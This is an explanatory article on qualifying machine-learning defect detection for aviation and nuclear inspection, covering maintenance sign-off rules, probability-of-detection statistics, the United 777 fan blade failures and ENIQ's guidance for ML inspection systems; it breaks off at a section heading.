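# Certifying machine-learning defect detection for safety-critical maintenance sign-off

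## How a maintenance release works and how inspection is scored

Machine-learning defect detection uses software that learns from labelled examples to find cracks, corrosion and other flaws in inspection data such as photographs, ultrasonic echoes or eddy-current traces. Airlines, nuclear operators and railways inspect on a schedule because metal fatigues, corrodes and wears in service, and an undetected flaw can cause an accident. Much of this work is non-destructive testing (NDT), which looks for defects without damaging the part, using ultrasound, eddy currents, X-rays, heat imaging or visual inspection.

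Vendors use the name "AI inspection" for products that do different jobs. Some capture data, such as a drone that photographs a fuselage. Some take measurements, such as a scanner that gives the depth of a dent. Others detect defects, and some recommend a disposition, which is the decision to accept, monitor, repair or reject. Some of this software follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning.

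Certifying a detection system requires establishing how often it misses defects and where its output enters the chain of people who vouch for the work. In aviation, that chain ends in a maintenance release, a signed statement that maintenance was done properly and the aircraft or part may return to service. Nuclear and rail inspections end in a qualified report or record instead of a release, but certification there also requires knowing how often the system misses defects.

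### From task card to signature

Suppose an airliner is in a European hangar for a scheduled check that includes a task card for eddy-current inspection of fastener holes in the fuselage skin. The probe is a small coil that induces currents in the metal. A crack disturbs these currents, which changes the signal on the instrument. The card refers the inspector to a non-destructive testing (NDT) instruction, which the UK regulator, the CAA, defines as a written description of the "precise steps to be followed". Mechanics remove panels and clean the area. The inspector sets up the instrument on a reference piece with a known flaw, then checks the holes one at a time.

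At one hole the trace jumps. This is an indication, a signal that may or may not come from a defect, and the inspector has to judge it in two steps. CEN's *prEN 4179* (2025), the draft of the current European standard for aerospace NDT staff, distinguishes interpretation from evaluation. Interpretation determines whether the indication is relevant, since a scratch or the edge of the hole can also move the trace. Evaluation then compares a relevant indication with the written acceptance criteria. An indication that the inspector dismisses during interpretation is therefore never checked against those criteria.

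If the hole fails the criteria, the inspector rejects it but does not usually choose the remedy. Under the European rule, point 145.A.50, the maintenance organisation must report a new defect to whoever is responsible for the aircraft's continuing airworthiness and get agreement to rectify it, according to *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-12 (B)* (2025) from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). If the hole passes, the inspector moves on.

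According to EASA's *Release to service of NDT tasks by Part-145 or Part-CAO organisations*, the inspector performs the NDT task and signs off the work order, but a different, licensed person releases the aircraft. That person's signature may also cover the removal and refitting of panels, or a whole base check in which the eddy-current task was one of many items. For an engine or component in the workshop, the organisation's own certifying staff sign an EASA Form 1. In a firm approved only for NDT, under a D1 rating, however, the NDT certifying staff both do the inspection and release it, though they cannot release an aircraft.

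*Commission Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014* (European Commission, 2014) defines certifying staff, who sign releases, as the personnel responsible for releasing an aircraft or component after maintenance. It counts inspection as maintenance, so an inspection that finds nothing and changes nothing on the aircraft still needs a release. The person who signs it will often be relying on a colleague's reading of a screen.

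### What the signature asserts

The current British version of the rule, in UK CAA's *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance* (2025), requires authorised certifying staff to issue the certificate on behalf of their organisation. Before they do, somebody must have verified that "all maintenance ordered has been properly carried out" under the organisation's procedures and with the proper maintenance data, and there must be "no known non-compliances which endanger flight safety". An older text, which survives in UK CAA's *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance*, has "no non-compliances which are known to endanger flight safety". The small change in wording means that a dangerous non-compliance the signatory knows about now prevents certification even if the signatory does not know it is dangerous.

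Neither wording covers a crack that nobody found. UK CAA's *GM1 145.A.50(a) Certification of maintenance* lists significant cracking of primary structure among the things that endanger flight safety, so a crack of that sort blocks the release once somebody reports it. If the inspection misses it, the certifying staff can sign in good faith, and every word of the certificate will be correct. (Who then answers in law is a separate matter.)

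The rule has also been vague about who does the verifying. The British text requires only that it "has been verified", while EASA's 2025 proposal requires the certifying staff member to do it. Even so, the standard release statement certifies only that the organisation carried out the specified work under Part-145, the European rules for maintenance organisations, and that "in respect to that work" the aircraft is considered ready for service.

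In an earlier proposal, described in EASA's *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2007-09* (2010), the agency proposed letting an NDT firm release its own work even if it found cracks, provided that it recorded them and told the organisation managing the aircraft. The certificate would cover the inspection, and someone else would have to repair the crack or properly defer the repair. Another organisation would then issue a final certificate, and its signatory would rely fully on the earlier ones. The agency described releasing an inspection with defects found as typical practice. The general rule is stricter about open defects. UK CAA's *AMC1 145.A.50(e) Certification of maintenance* says that 145.A.50(a) does not normally permit a release when there is a non-compliance, and asks for a procedure that tells the mechanic, the supervisor and the certifying staff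 how to raise the problem.

American law reaches a similar result through different rules. Section 43.9 of eCFR's *Part 43* (2026), the online text of the federal aircraft maintenance rules, requires the maintenance record to include a description of the work, the completion date, the name of whoever did the work if someone else approves it, and the approver's signature, certificate number and certificate type. The signature "constitutes the approval for return to service only for the work performed". Section 43.5 forbids anyone to approve an aircraft for return to service before that entry exists, and section 43.7 reserves the approval to people and organisations with the right certificates. Nothing in 43.9 requires the name or version of any software used in an inspection. The FAA (2025), the US regulator, issued its current guidance on these records, Advisory Circular 43-9D, in September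 2025.

For certain inspections, including those under the general operating rules of Part 91, section 43.11 replaces 43.9, and the person who signs normally makes a broader claim, that the aircraft itself "was determined to be in airworthy condition". Large airlines follow a different rule, *14 C.F.R. § 121.709*. Its release certifies that "no known condition exists that would make the airplane unairworthy", which again limits the claim to what is known, and that the aircraft is safe to operate "so far as the work performed is concerned".

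eCFR's *§ 43.13 Performance rules (general)* (2026) requires maintainers to use the methods in the manufacturer's current manual or instructions, or other methods acceptable to the FAA. If the manufacturer recommends special test equipment, maintainers must use it or an equivalent that the FAA accepts. They must also leave the aircraft in a condition "at least equal to its original or properly altered condition". An airline's own approved manual normally counts as an acceptable source of methods. So if an airline wants software to read its inspection data, the method must be in one of those documents or the FAA must accept it.

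### How inspectors qualify

European rules require people who carry out or control NDT on aircraft to hold a qualification under EN 4179, the European standard, or an equivalent that EASA recognises, as DAC Luxembourg's *National Aerospace NDT Board Luxembourg* explains. The American counterpart is NAS 410, and the UK NANDTB (2025), Britain's board for aerospace NDT, describes a joint timetable meant to keep the two standards aligned. BSI's *BS EN 4179* (2026) replaced the 2021 edition in February 2026 and, among other changes, added a points route to the highest grade. AIA, the American industry association, also introduced a points route in Revision 6 of NAS 410.

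An inspector's grade determines which decisions they may make. In the draft from CEN, trainees may not make accept-or-reject decisions or test alone. Level 1 staff follow work instructions and process parts, and may judge specific products only if the employer's written rules allow it and the senior specialist approves. Level 2 staff set up the equipment, interpret and evaluate indications, and accept or reject parts. Level 3 staff approve the procedures and can take technical responsibility for the whole facility. Employers certify their own inspectors, though an outside agency can train and examine them.

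Candidates for Level 2 take a general exam of at least 40 questions and a specific exam of at least 30, then inspect at least two test samples whose flaws they have not seen. They must find every flaw the examiner specified, score at least 70% on each examination and average at least 80%. Near vision is checked every year.

The draft also applies to people who "operate automatic interpretation or evaluation systems", so an inspector who uses such software also needs the qualification. It exempts researchers who develop new NDT technology for a Level 3 to approve later. Part-145 defines NDT more narrowly than everyday usage does, so some non-destructive inspections fall outside its definition. For those, UK CAA's *AMC 145.A.30(f) Personnel requirements* still calls for trained staff whose competence the organisation has assessed.

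All of this qualifies people, but the timing of inspections depends on how often an inspection finds a crack of a given length. Two test samples cannot establish that rate, although they can show that an inspector knows the job.

### Damage tolerance and the size of a miss

Aircraft designers assume that structures will crack. This approach is called damage tolerance, and it has its own section, 25.571, in the American design rules for large aeroplanes. *14 CFR Part 25* (2022), a copy of the rules from Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, lists that section under fatigue evaluation. Engineers work out how fast a crack grows under flight loads and at what length the part breaks. They then schedule inspections between the time a crack is large enough for inspectors to detect and the time it is large enough to break the part.

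Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors can find a 2 mm crack, the part breaks when the crack reaches 30 mm, and growth from 2 to 30 mm takes 12,000 flights. Inspecting every 6,000 flights guarantees two chances to find the crack before the part breaks. If the inspection method can only find cracks of at least 5 mm, and growth from 5 to 30 mm takes 7,000 flights, the same schedule on the same aircraft guarantees only one chance.

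A second inspection also helps less than it would if the two inspections were independent. Two independent inspections that each catch 90% of cracks would both miss only one crack in a hundred. But a crack missed the first time because sealant covered it, or because it lies at an awkward angle, may well be missed the second time for the same reason.

Safety therefore depends on the size of the largest crack that an inspection is likely to miss. The smallest crack it has ever found is of little use for judging safety, and a miss rate that doesn't specify crack size is even less useful.

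### Probability of detection

To score an inspection, testers need parts whose condition they know. A hit is a real defect that the inspector or the software reports, a miss is a real defect that they don't report, and a false call is a reported defect that isn't there. The probability of detection (POD) is the chance that the inspection finds a defect of a given size.

In a typical trial the specimens have cracks of many lengths, and the testers record each as a 1 (hit) or a 0 (miss). They then fit a curve through the ones and zeros. A common choice is the logistic hit/miss model:

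POD(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b0 + b1 ln a)))

Here a is the crack size, ln is the natural logarithm, and b0 and b1 are numbers fitted to the data. A larger b1 makes the curve steeper. The size at which the inspection finds half the cracks is exp(−b0/b1).

If b0 = 0 and b1 = 4, with a in millimetres, the inspection finds about 6% of cracks 0.5 mm long, 50% at 1 mm, 90% at 1.73 mm, 94% at 2 mm and 99% at 3 mm. The same inspector will miss 72% of the cracks in a set of specimens where half are 0.5 mm and half are 1 mm, but under 4% in a set where half are 2 mm and half are 3 mm. The inspector could therefore look hopeless or excellent, depending on which figure is published.

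The 1.73 mm is an estimate, because another batch of specimens would have produced a slightly different curve. Statisticians allow for this by drawing a 95% lower confidence bound on the curve and finding the defect size at which the bound reaches 90%. Defects of this size, called a90/95, have at least a 90% chance of being detected, with 95% confidence. The a90/95 is always larger than the estimate, and testing more specimens generally brings the two closer.

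With a positive b1, the model's curve must approach 100% as cracks get longer, so it can't account for lapses that have little to do with crack size, such as an inspector skipping a hole or looking away at the wrong moment. Where such lapses matter, the fitted curve will overstate how well the inspection finds large cracks, which are the most dangerous.

A simpler test for a single flaw size requires the inspection to find all 29 of 29 flaws. If the true chance of detection were only 90%, the chance of 29 hits in 29 independent attempts would be 0.9 to the power 29, or about 0.047. An inspection no better than 90% would therefore pass less than 5% of the time, so a perfect score demonstrates 90% detection at 95% confidence. A perfect score on 28 flaws falls just short of 95% confidence, because the corresponding chance is 0.052.

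A plan that allows one miss needs 46 flaws, and one that allows two needs 61. The testers have to choose the plan before the test begins. If they start with 29 flaws, see one miss and then continue to 46, an inspection that detects 90% of flaws has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises to about 7%.

Good inspections often fail the test too. One that finds 95% of flaws has only a 23% chance of finding all 29, and even one that finds 99% fails about a quarter of the time. A trial may therefore fail because the sample was too small to demonstrate the true detection rate. A Level 2 practical examination might include as few as two flaws, if each sample had only one. Finding both would demonstrate a detection rate of just 22% at the same confidence.

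An inspector can score 29 out of 29 on the 29-flaw test by calling every specimen cracked, so a useful trial also includes plenty of sound specimens and reports the false calls.

### Thresholds and false calls

Most inspection instruments and classifiers produce a number for each spot they examine, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which that number counts as an indication. Sound metal gives a range of readings because of surface roughness, geometry and electrical noise, and cracked metal gives a range too. If the two ranges overlap, any threshold will miss some cracks, flag some sound metal, or both.

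In a hypothetical set of 10,000 fastener holes, ten have cracks, all the same size. Readings average 0 for sound holes and 3 for cracked ones, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The expected results are as follows.

| Threshold | Cracks missed, out of 10 | False calls, out of 9,990 sound holes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 1,585 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 667 |
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 227 |

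Lowering the threshold from the highest setting to the lowest finds between one and two more cracks but adds more than 1,300 false calls. A person has to recheck each of these, perhaps with another method, and an inspector who has cleared several hundred false calls in a row may not give the next call much attention. Even at the highest threshold, only about 8 of some 236 flagged holes are cracked.

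A better sensor or algorithm can reduce both missed cracks and false calls, because it separates the readings from cracked and uncracked holes more clearly. If readings from cracked holes averaged 4 instead of 3, a threshold of 2.0 would miss 0.2 cracks and produce no additional false calls. Moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Buyers therefore need vendors to quote both the a90/95 and the false-call rate at the same threshold. If the threshold is changed after the trial, the inspection is no longer the one that passed.

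### How a classifier learns

A supervised classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, often millions, called weights. Developers gather images or signals, and people label each one as showing a defect or not. The function turns each image or signal into a score, commonly between 0 and 1. A training program compares the score with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, going through the examples repeatedly. With so many weights, the model can memorise its examples, so developers keep some data out of training. They use one part, the validation set, to choose settings and the threshold, and leave another, the test set, alone until the end. Then they freeze the model, which means it stops learning and the version is fixed. The most convincing test is a blind trial, in which neither the developers nor the people being tested know what defects the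 samples or data contain.

Accuracy, the usual headline figure from such tests, is close to useless when defects are rare. In the fastener-hole example, a program that classifies every hole as sound is 99.9% accurate and misses all ten cracks. The scores also depend on correct labels. If the person who labelled the images overlooked a crack, the model is trained to classify cracks of that kind as sound metal, and a test set labelled by the same person will count that mistake as correct.

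Test sets can also be smaller than they look. Developers short of real cracks may photograph the same one twenty times, under different lights and from different angles. If they train the model on some of these photographs and test it on the rest, it gets credit for recognising a crack it was trained on. Even if they use all twenty only for testing, the photographs still show a single crack, and the calculation behind 29 out of 29 requires 29 separate cracks.

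## The cracked fan blade of United flight 1175, and how often human inspectors miss defects

On 13 February 2018 a United Airlines Boeing 777 was cruising at 36,000 feet, about 120 miles from Honolulu, when the crew heard a loud bang and the aircraft began to shake violently. A fan blade in the right engine, a hollow titanium part about a metre long, had snapped near its base. Most of the engine's inlet and fan cowls tore away, and fragments punched two small holes in the fuselage. The crew shut down the engine and landed with no injuries on board. The *Aviation Incident Final Report* from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, traced the break to a fatigue crack that had started on the wall of the blade's internal cavity, where nobody could see it.

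The engine's manufacturer, Pratt & Whitney, had inspected the blade for internal cracks twice, in March 2010 and July 2015. Both times it used thermal acoustic imaging (TAI), a method it had developed around 2005 for hollow blades. Technicians coat the blade with heat-conducting paint and vibrate it with sound. The faces of a crack rub together and warm up, and a thermal camera records the warm spot on the surface. A computer processes the images, and an inspector judges them on a monitor. The NTSB describes no machine learning in this system, and the inspector makes the decision.

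The 2010 images showed a small indication where the crack began, and the 2015 images showed a larger one in the same area. The inspectors attributed both to a flaw in the paint, and the 2015 record includes the note "paint". The blade went back into service and broke 1,464 flights later.

Paint should have seemed a less plausible explanation the second time. Technicians apply the paint for each inspection, so a flaw in the 2010 paint should not have reappeared larger and in the same place five years later. The inspector could have had the blade repainted and scanned again, or sent it to a process engineer, who could order ultrasound or X-rays.

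Two inspectors did this work, one on each shift. The engineers who developed TAI trained the first-shift inspector, who trained the second-shift inspector, who passed the blade in 2015. Both said they had received about 40 hours of on-the-job training. By comparison, certification in eddy-current inspection takes 40 hours in a classroom and 1,200 hours of practice, and ultrasonic inspection takes 1,600 hours of practice. The second-shift inspector had worked at the company for more than 34 years and was a lead NDT inspector. Pratt & Whitney offered TAI training but kept both inspectors out of it so they could clear a backlog of blades.

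The inspector also could not learn from results, because rejected blades went to an engineer and nobody reported back on whether they had been cracked.

Pratt & Whitney classed TAI as a "new and emerging technology", so industry practice did not require it to have a formal training programme, certified TAI inspectors or a Level 3 specialist on staff. The label made sense in 2005, but the company was still using it in 2018, after inspecting more than 9,000 blades. The NTSB listed the probable cause as the fracture of the blade due to the "continued classification of the TAI inspection process as a new and emerging technology". It found that lack of training had led the inspector to an "incorrect evaluation of an indication", and that the engineers' failure to give feedback had contributed to the fracture.

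### Where the inspection failed

An inspection can fail to catch a defect at any of four steps: capture, detection, interpretation and disposition. During capture, the sensor has to record some trace of the defect. During detection, a person or program has to pick out that trace as an indication.

Capture and detection worked in both inspections of the blade from flight 1175. Inspectors had noticed the spot, because they wrote "paint" beside it. The error was in interpretation, where they mistook a crack for a paint defect. The disposition followed from that mistake, because a blade with poor paint and no crack is fit to fly.

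Afternoon sun through the inspection room's large windows produced ghost images, and in summer the scanners also picked up workers who came in from the hot shop floor to cool off. Pratt & Whitney later tinted the windows, put up screens and installed warning lights. This interference did not hide this crack, but inspectors who regularly see false warm spots may get used to explaining them away.

A better detector alone would have pointed to a spot the inspector had already seen. The shop needed either a rule against one person dismissing a repeated indication or a dependable way to tell cracks from paint flaws. Software might learn to tell the two apart, but its developers would need confirmed examples. By January 2023 Pratt & Whitney had confirmed only 17 cracked blades of this type, not counting three that broke off completely in service. That is fewer than the 29 flaws needed for the simplest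 test of a 90% detection rate, even if none were used for training.

Software did raise an alarm in a later case, which involved another United 777 with the next serial number. Thomas (2021), in *Near identical engine failure for United Airlines in 2018*, dates the NTSB's report on flight 1175 to 30 June 2020. Less than eight months later, on 20 February 2021, flight 328 lost a fan blade from the same type of engine minutes after leaving Denver. The engine caught fire and parts of its casing fell on a suburb, but again no one was injured.

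Pratt & Whitney had inspected the blade in 2014 and 2016. According to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, published in September 2023, the TAI software identified two faint indications in 2016, very close to where the crack that broke the blade began. The inspector categorised them as "extraneous", probably camera noise or loose grit inside the blade. The written procedure called for either a repaint and second scan or a team review, but NTSB found no evidence that either was done.

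After the 2018 failure, Pratt & Whitney reviewed its records for all 9,606 inspected blades, and Aviation Week's *Fan Blade Fatigue Evidence In United 777 Engine Failure* reports that about 300 blades were taken out of service. The reviewers re-examined the 2016 images of the flight 328 blade and accepted the original reading, even though they knew that a similar misreading had already led to an engine failure. A second look at the same images by people who can see the first verdict is much weaker than an independent inspection.

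In December 2020, between the two United failures, a Japan Airlines 777 lost a blade of the same type while climbing out of Naha. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2022) concluded that the inspection method and its intervals were probably insufficient to detect the defect, which lay in a curved part of the blade's interior. This problem arises before inspectors interpret the images, so training them in interpretation would do little to help them find a crack that the images do not show.

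### How the blade inspections changed

For flight 328, the NTSB named the blade's fatigue failure as the probable cause and listed inadequate inspection and overly long inspection intervals as contributing factors. Pratt & Whitney had every blade in the fleet scanned before it flew again. It then cut the TAI interval from 6,500 flight cycles to 1,000 and added ultrasonic inspection, which can find smaller cracks. The FAA made these changes mandatory in April 2022. By September 2023, the ultrasonic inspection interval was 275 cycles.

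The crack's growth rate explains the choice of inspection intervals. The crack took an estimated 3,150 cycles to grow from 1.6 mm to 5.1 mm, and the blade broke 2,979 cycles after the 2016 inspection. On those figures, the crack was already a little over 1.6 mm deep when the inspector dismissed the indications. If inspections can find cracks 1.6 mm or deeper, a 6,500-cycle interval does not guarantee an inspection during that growth. A 1,000-cycle interval guarantees three inspections, and a 275-cycle interval guarantees eleven.

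The change of method matters as much as the shorter interval, because ultrasound doesn't depend on thermal paint or on heat from a rubbing crack. But it produces false calls. By January 2023 it had given indications in 102 blades. Pratt & Whitney cut up 15 of them, prioritizing those that looked most likely to be cracked, and confirmed cracks in nine.

### What formal qualification might have changed

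Full qualification tests the equipment, the procedure and the people together. For TAI, both inspectors could have judged a mixture of cracked blades and sound blades with bad paint in a blind trial. The trial would have had a good chance of exposing the mistake made with flight 1175's blade. It could also have measured the size of crack that TAI tends to miss, which was the weakness in the Japanese case.

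The NTSB's narrower finding concerns training and certifying the inspectors, but certification alone might not have been enough. On flight 328, the procedure already required a further check, and there is no sign that anyone carried it out. Qualification would also have needed a way to ensure that inspectors kept following the procedure they had qualified with.

Formally qualified nuclear inspectors have also missed visible flaws. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes flaws at the Shearon Harris and Palisades plants that inspectors missed but reviewers could clearly see in the recorded data. Reviewers found these mistakes because the data had been saved. *Human Factors Aspects of Non-Destructive Testing in the Nuclear Power Context* (Enkvist, Edland and Svenson, 1999) notes that in manual ultrasonic inspection, the operator normally judges the signal on the screen while moving the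 probe, without recording it.

### How often unaided inspectors miss defects

Investigations explain how an inspector missed a particular defect, but only trials can measure how often inspectors miss defects. The trials test people working without seeing an automated result, and their miss rates are the baseline for judging software.

More than 80% of inspections on large airliners are visual. For the FAA's *Visual Inspection Research Project Report on Benchmark Inspections* (1996), Sandia National Laboratories brought in twelve working inspectors from four airlines. Each spent two days on ten tasks, working at a normal pace with a torch, mirrors and magnifiers. Most of the tasks were on a retired Boeing 737. One task used panels that imitated fuselage lap joints, with 117 cracks growing from under rivet heads and 382 places where an inspector could wrongly report a crack. Another included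 98 tie-clips (small fittings in the roof of the fuselage), of which 24 were cracked.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, started the Programme for the Assessment of NDT in Industry (PANI) in 1997. Bainbridge and McGrath (2001), in *Non-Destructive Testing*, describe its first round-robin trial, in which operators took turns inspecting the same parts. Twenty ultrasonic operators, who all held a Level II qualification and averaged 15 years in the trade, examined welded vessels and pipework set up to be as awkward to reach as on a real site. The main score covers the 16 operators who inspected most of the pieces, and 20 defects that only ultrasound could be expected to find.

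Bainbridge and McGrath also give the range from one part of PISC III, an international series of trials on nuclear components. The test piece in that part was easier to inspect, a thick block with a simple weld and cracks 10 to 15 mm deep.

| Trial | Average share missed | Best to worst inspector | False calls per inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, lap-joint cracks, by eye | 52% | 34% to 81% | 2 to 40, of 382 possible |
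| FAA, cracked tie-clips, by eye | 30% | 13% to 50% | 1 to 12, of 74 possible |
| PANI, weld defects, by ultrasound | 44% | 30% to 70% | Few |
| PISC III, cracks in a thick block | Not given | 4% to 33% | Not given |

The FAA rows each cover 11 of the 12 inspectors, because the twelfth marked cracked rivets on the lap joints instead of individual cracks and did not inspect the tie-clips. The lap-joint scoring is slightly strict, since an inspector who marked one crack at a rivet but not the crack next to it still scores a miss.

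These rates don't measure how often airlines miss dangerous cracks. The FAA cautions that many of the cracks on the aircraft were smaller than those manufacturers and airlines count on finding when they set inspection schedules. Some of the PANI defects were in a wall thinner than the ultrasonic standard covered. The same operators found 59 out of 60 on a plain vessel weld. A claim that software "outperforms human inspectors" therefore means little unless the vendor specifies the part, the defect sizes and the inspection method.

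Results varied widely between inspectors. On the lap joints, eleven of the twelve reached an estimated 90% chance of detection at crack lengths between 4 and 9 mm, but the twelfth needed 23 mm. Inspectors using eddy-current instruments on the same panels typically reached 90% at about 2.5 mm. One visual inspector found 73 cracks and made 40 false calls, while another found 69 and made 2. Many of the false calls were requests for an eddy-current check, which would have taken time but not necessarily led to a needless repair.

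Good inspectors are hard to identify in advance. The person who came last on the lap joints found 12 of the 13 obvious flaws on the aircraft itself, among the best results in the group. In a related experiment with 24 people on most of the same panels, qualified inspectors found 50% of the cracks, and mechanics and other maintenance staff found 45%.

Sandia's researchers used video to separate failures to notice a crack from failures to recognise one. Inspectors stopped to examine only 44% to 69% of the defective rivets. Once they had stopped, most usually judged the rivet correctly, although one reported fewer than half of the defects examined. Inspectors therefore missed more defects by not noticing them than by misjudging them, the opposite of the two United cases, so detection software has more to offer on the rivets than it had on the fan blades. Misjudgment may matter more when inspectors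 use instruments. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Operator performance in non destructive testing* attributes much of the problem to how operators assess indications, and notes that results vary even when a machine does the scanning, probably because operators apply different criteria.

A large defect can also draw attention away from a smaller one. All twelve inspectors reported a frame on the 737 that had cracked right through, but only three reported a clearly visible crack, about 18 mm long, five inches above the break. Some may have stopped looking, and at least one moved on deliberately, assuming the repair would deal with the whole frame.

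An inspector who finds a defect can still make the wrong decision about whether to accept the component. The PANI operators tended to overestimate the height of small defects and underestimate that of large ones. On the trial's best-fit line, a defect 8 mm high would measure about 4.6 mm, an error that could be large enough for an inspector to accept a component that should be rejected.

A second trial, PANI 2, set out to measure the benefit of the improved procedures recommended after the first. According to *Programme for the Assessment of NDT in Industry*, from the British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing (BINDT), the variation between operators was large enough to obscure that benefit. Because of this variation, comparing software with the average operator can easily make the software look better than it is. A program that found 12 of the 20 PANI defects would beat the average operator,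 but seven of the 16 operators found a larger share. If the program replaced one of those seven, the plant would miss more defects.

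## Europe's nuclear procedure for qualifying machine-learning inspection

Since 1995, European nuclear plants have had a common method for qualifying an inspection's equipment, procedure and people. Guidance on applying it to machine learning followed in 2021. Both come from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), a group led by electricity utilities. The method grew out of the PISC III trials on nuclear components, and its current edition is *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026).

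ENIQ's documents are guidance, and each country sets its own rules. Sweden's are strict. *PBM2*, a Swedish document on in-service inspection, quotes the national requirement that inspections of reactor pressure vessels and certain other components use systems qualified to detect, characterise and size defects reliably.

### Technical justification and practical trials

The plant operator starts by specifying the component, the defects that the inspection must find and the errors it is allowed to make. If nobody can say which defects might occur or where, ENIQ considers qualification impossible, because there is no target to test against. A qualification body, a panel of experts independent of commercial and operational pressure, then weighs two kinds of evidence.

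One part of the procedure is the technical justification, a written case that the inspection can do its job. It draws on physics, computer models, laboratory studies and experience in other plants. It also identifies the "essential parameters", which are the features of the equipment, defects and component that significantly affect the result, and gives the range within which each may vary. The other part is a set of practical trials on test pieces with known flaws. Some of these trials are blind. In the others, called open trials, the inspection team knows about the flaws and has to explain its results to the qualification body.

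ENIQ asks for both test-piece trials and physical reasoning because realistic test pieces are expensive and can contain only a small fraction of the flaws that might occur. A purely statistical demonstration, such as finding 29 out of 29 flaws of one size, often needs more flaws than anyone can supply. Physical reasoning can let a few worst-case flaws stand in for many easier ones. For example, a crack tilted away from an ultrasonic beam reflects less sound back to the probe. If a team can find a small crack at the worst tilt, there is good reason to expect it to find larger cracks that face the beam.

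The qualification body certifies procedures and equipment separately from people. A procedure's certificate can last indefinitely if nothing changes, while ENIQ recommends that a person's certificate expire. ENIQ also warns that qualification alone cannot ensure that people perform well during the real inspection, and suggests audits, repeat inspections and reducing excessive time pressure.

The fifth edition, published in April 2026, changed little for machine learning. It reorganised several sections, expanded the advice on setting up a qualification body, and added the machine-learning guidance to its list of recommended practices. It still treats a procedure as unsuitable for qualification if the procedure does not describe its decision steps in full detail, which nobody can do for a neural network with millions of weights. The rule is meant to keep results from depending too much on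 one expert's experience. A fixed program does not have that problem, so it can arguably meet the purpose of the rule without meeting its wording.

### Four uses of a model

ENIQ's guidance on machine learning is *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), known as Recommended Practice 13. It concentrates on supervised models and distinguishes four uses by how much of the data a human analyst still reads.

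| Use of the model | What the analyst reads | What needs qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | Everything, independently of the model | The model, if its results could influence the analyst |
| Support | Everything, with the model's alerts | The model, because its alerts influence the analyst |
| Triage | Only the areas the model flags | Mainly detection and positioning, plus any sizing or characterisation the model does |
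| Autonomous analysis | Nothing | Detection, positioning, characterisation and sizing |

A second reader might seem to need no qualification, since the analyst still does the whole job. ENIQ considers this argument and rejects it. Analysts may be influenced by the model even when the two analyses are supposed to be independent, and the arrangement then turns into the second use, support. ENIQ concludes that a model needs qualification however the plant uses it. (The European aviation regulator takes a different view of when tools need qualification.)

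The argument is convincing where analysts can revise their findings after seeing the model's. ENIQ says one benefit of a second reader is that it can expose an analyst's false calls. But a poor model could also lead the analyst to withdraw a correct call and so miss a defect. A plant could reduce this risk by having analysts record their findings first and by letting the model add indications but never remove them. An analyst who knows that software will check the data might still read it less carefully.

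After analysts missed flaws in recorded data at Shearon Harris and Palisades, research for the NRC recommended that two reviewers read the data independently, in a room free of distractions and interruptions.

How a plant uses a model can matter more than the model's quality. Suppose a model and an analyst each find 95% of flaws, and their errors are independent. If both read everything and the plant follows up anything that either reports, they jointly miss 0.25% of flaws. In triage, the analyst reads only the areas the model flags. If the analyst still recognises 95% of the flaws in those areas, the pair miss 9.75%, almost forty times as many. Analysts may find more flaws when they have less to read, but they will still miss any flaw in an area the model doesn't flag.

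Triage also shifts responsibility for unflagged areas to the model, whereas in ENIQ's second use it can rest with the analyst, who has seen all the data. Ship-classification societies, which set and check technical standards for ships, face the same question of who is responsible. Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* covers data quality, validation, explainability, cybersecurity and human oversight for industries including shipping and offshore energy. It keeps responsibility for inspection outcomes with people, which is harder to do when software selects the data they see.

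### What changes when the system includes a model

ENIQ requires a frozen model. If the model kept learning, its performance could change during or after qualification, and the certificate would no longer describe the software in use. To allow for improvement, ENIQ suggests that the plant inspect with the frozen model while a second model learns from the new data. Nobody may use the second model's results in an inspection until that model has been qualified as a new version.

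The guidance also separates three sets of data: the developers' training data, their test data, and a third set that the qualification body designs, controls and uses only for qualification. Without this separation, developers could keep adjusting the model until it scored well on the particular flaws in the qualification test. Suppose ten versions of a model each find 90% of flaws, with independent errors, and take the same 29-flaw test. The chance that at least one finds all 29 is about 38%, although none is better than 90% overall. Repeated attempts at the same qualification set would cause the same problem, even if the flaws' locations stayed secret.

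For conventional inspections, ENIQ prefers an open trial of the procedure and, where needed, a blind trial of the people. Recommended Practice 13 combines these into one blind trial for a machine-learning system, because the operator has a smaller role and an open trial would reveal the test flaws to the developers. The combined trial still includes some flaws below the required size, so the qualification body can see how much margin the system has. Human analysts who work with the model still take a separate blind test. The 2026 methodology still recommends separate trials and does not mention this exception, so a qualification body has to decide which advice to follow.

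In a conventional blind trial, the worst cases are flaws that are physically hard to detect, such as small or badly angled cracks. A trial of a machine-learning model must also include flaws that are under-represented in its training data, which ENIQ says may be worst cases too. The model may overfit, meaning that it learns its examples too closely and fails on new ones. It can then miss an indication that a human would notice at once. To choose such flaws, the qualification body has to know what was in the training data, and ENIQ asks for a description of that data in the technical justification.

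This undermines the reasoning that lets conventional trials use so few flaws. A model that finds the physically hardest crack may still miss an easier one of a kind that was rare in its training data. ENIQ accepts that the case for a model will depend more on experiments and less on physics, but does not say how many extra flaws a trial would need to compensate.

As a last special measure, ENIQ advises plants to watch the false-call rate closely once the model is in use. False calls often get less attention than misses in a qualification, but a rise in them may warn of trouble before the model misses a flaw. The model should perform worse on data that differ from its training examples, and it has far more opportunities for false calls than for misses because most inspected metal is sound.

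### The first qualified use, at Ringhals

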